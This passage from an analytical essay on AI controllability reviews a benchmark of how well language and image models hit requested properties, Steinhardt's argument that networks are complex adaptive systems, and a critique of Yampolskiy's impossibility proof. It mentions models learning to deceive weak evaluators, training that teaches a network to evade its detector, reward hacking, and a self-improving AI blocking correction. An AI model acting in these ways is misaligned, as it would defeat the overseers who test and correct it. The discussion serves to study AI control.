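No model was best at every task, and a model's result on one task did not reliably predict its result on another. Qwen3-4B did perfectly on even and odd numbers but had hardly any control over word length, where it tended to fall back on stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. Without worked examples, none of the three models could cover the whole range of formality in five turns. (For Gemma3-4B on even and odd numbers, the table follows the paper's appendix, although the main text describes the results as strong.)

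In a comparison of Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, control over formality, text length and word length improved with model size. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for a formality chosen at random.

Feedback helped less than the heater example would suggest. After each attempt, the user's message gave both the requested formality and the measured one, yet the models often overshot. In one conversation, the user asked Qwen3-4B for 25.65%, and it produced 12.27%, then 25.24% after one correction. In another, the user asked for 96.31%. The model began at 99.72%, and four corrections lowered this only to 99.64%. Both scores were within the test's tolerance of ten percentage points. The first correction produced a sentence ending in "at once", and the others changed this to "immediately",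 then to "without delay", then back again.

Image generators also performed poorly. When prompted for a specific number of objects, from 0 to 20, on a white background, the best model, FLUX-s, was typically off by about 3.5 objects. When prompted to put an object in a corner, the models tended to place it in the centre.

### Reaching a value and getting it on request

The results for colour saturation show a weakness in the definition, which a model can meet by producing the full range of outputs even if they don't match what users request. FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, produced the full range of saturation, so Cheng and colleagues call them theoretically controllable in the appendix. In the main text, however, they say that saturation is not controllable. The correlations between requested and actual saturation were below 0.1. The researchers therefore report how closely results match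 requests as well as how much of the range a model covers, and a developer needs both measures.

In another respect the test is stricter than it looks. Suppose a user can get an odd number from 95% of openings but never from the other 5%. Odd numbers then meet the 90% standard, but a sample of 57 random openings will almost certainly include at least one of the bad ones, and the method then drops odd numbers from the estimate. This contradicts a footnote in the paper, which says the method leaves out nothing that meets the standard. The strictness may partly explain how SmolLM3-3B could fail on even and odd numbers despite high average accuracy. Some of the reported lack of control could therefore come from a few awkward openings rather than a general failure.

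The guarantee also holds only for the chosen openings, messages and measuring program. In the formality test, another language model wrote the openings, and the messages followed fixed templates. The results provide no evidence about a user who argues, writes in another language or talks to the model for three hours. Cheng and colleagues say that a guarantee doesn't transfer to a new setting.

The method also misses rare outputs, because it discards anything less probable than $p$. This is reasonable when measuring sentence lengths, but dangerous when the rare output is instructions for making a nerve agent. To detect unsafe answers that occur once in a million conversations, with two bins (safe and unsafe) and $\delta = 0.05$, a developer would need about 3.7 million conversations for each opening. Even then, random messages don't represent an adversary well, because an adversary searches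 for a prompt that works, as Bhargava and colleagues did.

### Networks as complex adaptive systems

All these methods assume that the model does not adapt to people's attempts to control it. In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt disputed this assumption. He argued that deep networks, like cities, ecosystems and financial markets, are complex adaptive systems, whose many components interact and adapt to their environment and to one another. In a network, the components are the weights and layers.

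Such systems have two features that make them hard to control. One is emergence, which means that large-scale behaviour doesn't reduce easily to smaller-scale behaviour, so nobody can trace a failure to a single component. The other is feedback among the components, which can cancel or magnify an outside intervention. For example, when a city builds a motorway to relieve congestion, the new road can attract enough drivers to make traffic worse.

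Steinhardt argues that the usual engineering remedies fail in complex systems. Testing a public campaign on many audiences may not make it reliable, because a counterculture can arise in response to it. Modularity erodes, as when the branches of the US government found ways to extend their powers beyond the original separation. Redundancy, though normally useful, makes the system harder to analyse and less responsive. For example, closing one street moves the traffic to the next. Similarly, in the Hydra effect, later layers of a neural network make up for a missing one.

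He recommends several precautions, including using a greater variety of models and training them to have limited aims. His most specific recommendation is to start with good evaluators, which is safer because only a large and improbable change in a model's behaviour could fool them. A developer who starts with easily fooled evaluators and gradually improves them may teach the model to deceive a little better each time. Doctors avoid low doses of antibiotics for a similar reason, since the bacteria that survive can evolve resistance.

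One reader replied that the argument is partly circular, since people call a system complex when they find it hard to understand. This is a little unfair, because Steinhardt defines complexity by interaction and adaptation. But it does mean that his examples have to carry the claim that such systems resist control, and the same reader objected that most of them are single attempts. A city can respond to the traffic on its new motorway. Stockholm introduced a congestion charge in 2006, and traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth and mostly stayed down. The reader also asked whether the US government would have behaved worse without its separation of powers, which Steinhardt doesn't consider. (GPT-4 had written some of the post's examples, which the reader took as evidence that GPT-4 was fairly easy to control.)

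Repeated correction is easier with a network than with a city. As Belrose and Pope pointed out, a developer can restore the old weights and try something else. Claude Sonnet 5 used repeated attempts to improve ten behaviours of another model. A model's weights don't normally change while people use it, so they can't adapt to a safeguard as drivers adapt to a road. They do adapt during training, where the comparison with drivers is much better. Reward hacking is adaptation to a flawed measure, and training against a detector can teach a network to evade that detector.

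Steinhardt himself raised the objection that neurons, unlike drivers, animals or firms, are not agents. He replied that groups of neurons might come to act like agents, as a compulsion in a human brain can seem to defend itself, and that networks interact with people, who are agents. The first reply is speculative, but the second is convincing, because users look for another forbidden prompt when a developer blocks one, and nobody can reset the users. Steinhardt also conceded that resistance to change and emergent goals, the worst problems of complex systems, were not yet common in deep networks.

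### An argument that control is impossible

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, even in principle. He illustrates four kinds of control with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops on the hard shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for orders.

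His proof against explicit control is a paradox in which someone orders the AI to disobey. If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has not followed the order, so no AI can follow this order.

A contradictory order is impossible to follow, but this has little to do with AI. A waiter couldn't follow one either, though he can still follow other orders. The fault is in the set of commands. The passenger can still stop the car with a different command, and a designer can make the system reject contradictory orders or accept only a fixed list. Yampolskiy accepts that a program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable, and nobody can give that program a contradictory order.

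He argues against delegated control on the grounds that an AI acting on the wishes of a wiser, future humanity would not be under the control of present people, which is close to true by definition. He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between the two extremes that trade safety for control without guaranteeing either. His proof concerns complete safety and control with 100% certainty, a standard that no airliner meets. He doesn't measure the trade-off or prove how bad it must be, and he allows that a suitably balanced system could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk.

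Yampolskiy also draws on control theory. He notes that some systems have states that no input can reach, as in the example with $B = (1, 0)$, but this doesn't show that AI is such a system. He cites Conant and Ashby to claim that people would have to model a superintelligence to control it, which is more than their theorem supports. He also cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, which requires a regulator to have enough different responses for the disturbances it faces. But one response can handle many disturbances, as when a circuit breaker cuts the power for every kind of overload. Ashby's remark that a regulator guided only by errors can never be perfect is correct, but it doesn't rule out imperfect control.

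A system can give different people different permissions. A bank's computer accepts commands from its administrators that it rejects from customers, and an AI developer can try to limit users in a similar way. Yampolskiy overlooks this when he poses another dilemma, that either malicious users can control the AI, which is dangerous, or they can't, in which case the rest of us have lost control as well. Limits on users may fail, but that is a practical problem, not a contradiction.

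Yampolskiy has a better argument that doesn't depend on the paradox. He is mainly concerned with a superintelligence that improves itself, and he says people will get only one chance to control it. Feedback can make up for an imperfect model by measuring errors and correcting them after they happen. If the first serious error leaves nobody able to correct it, people have to predict the system's behaviour correctly in advance, and such predictions are weak for learned systems. Yampolskiy asserts but doesn't prove that advanced AI will put people in this position. Whether it does depends on whether smaller failures give warning beforehand and whether the system can block attempts to correct it.
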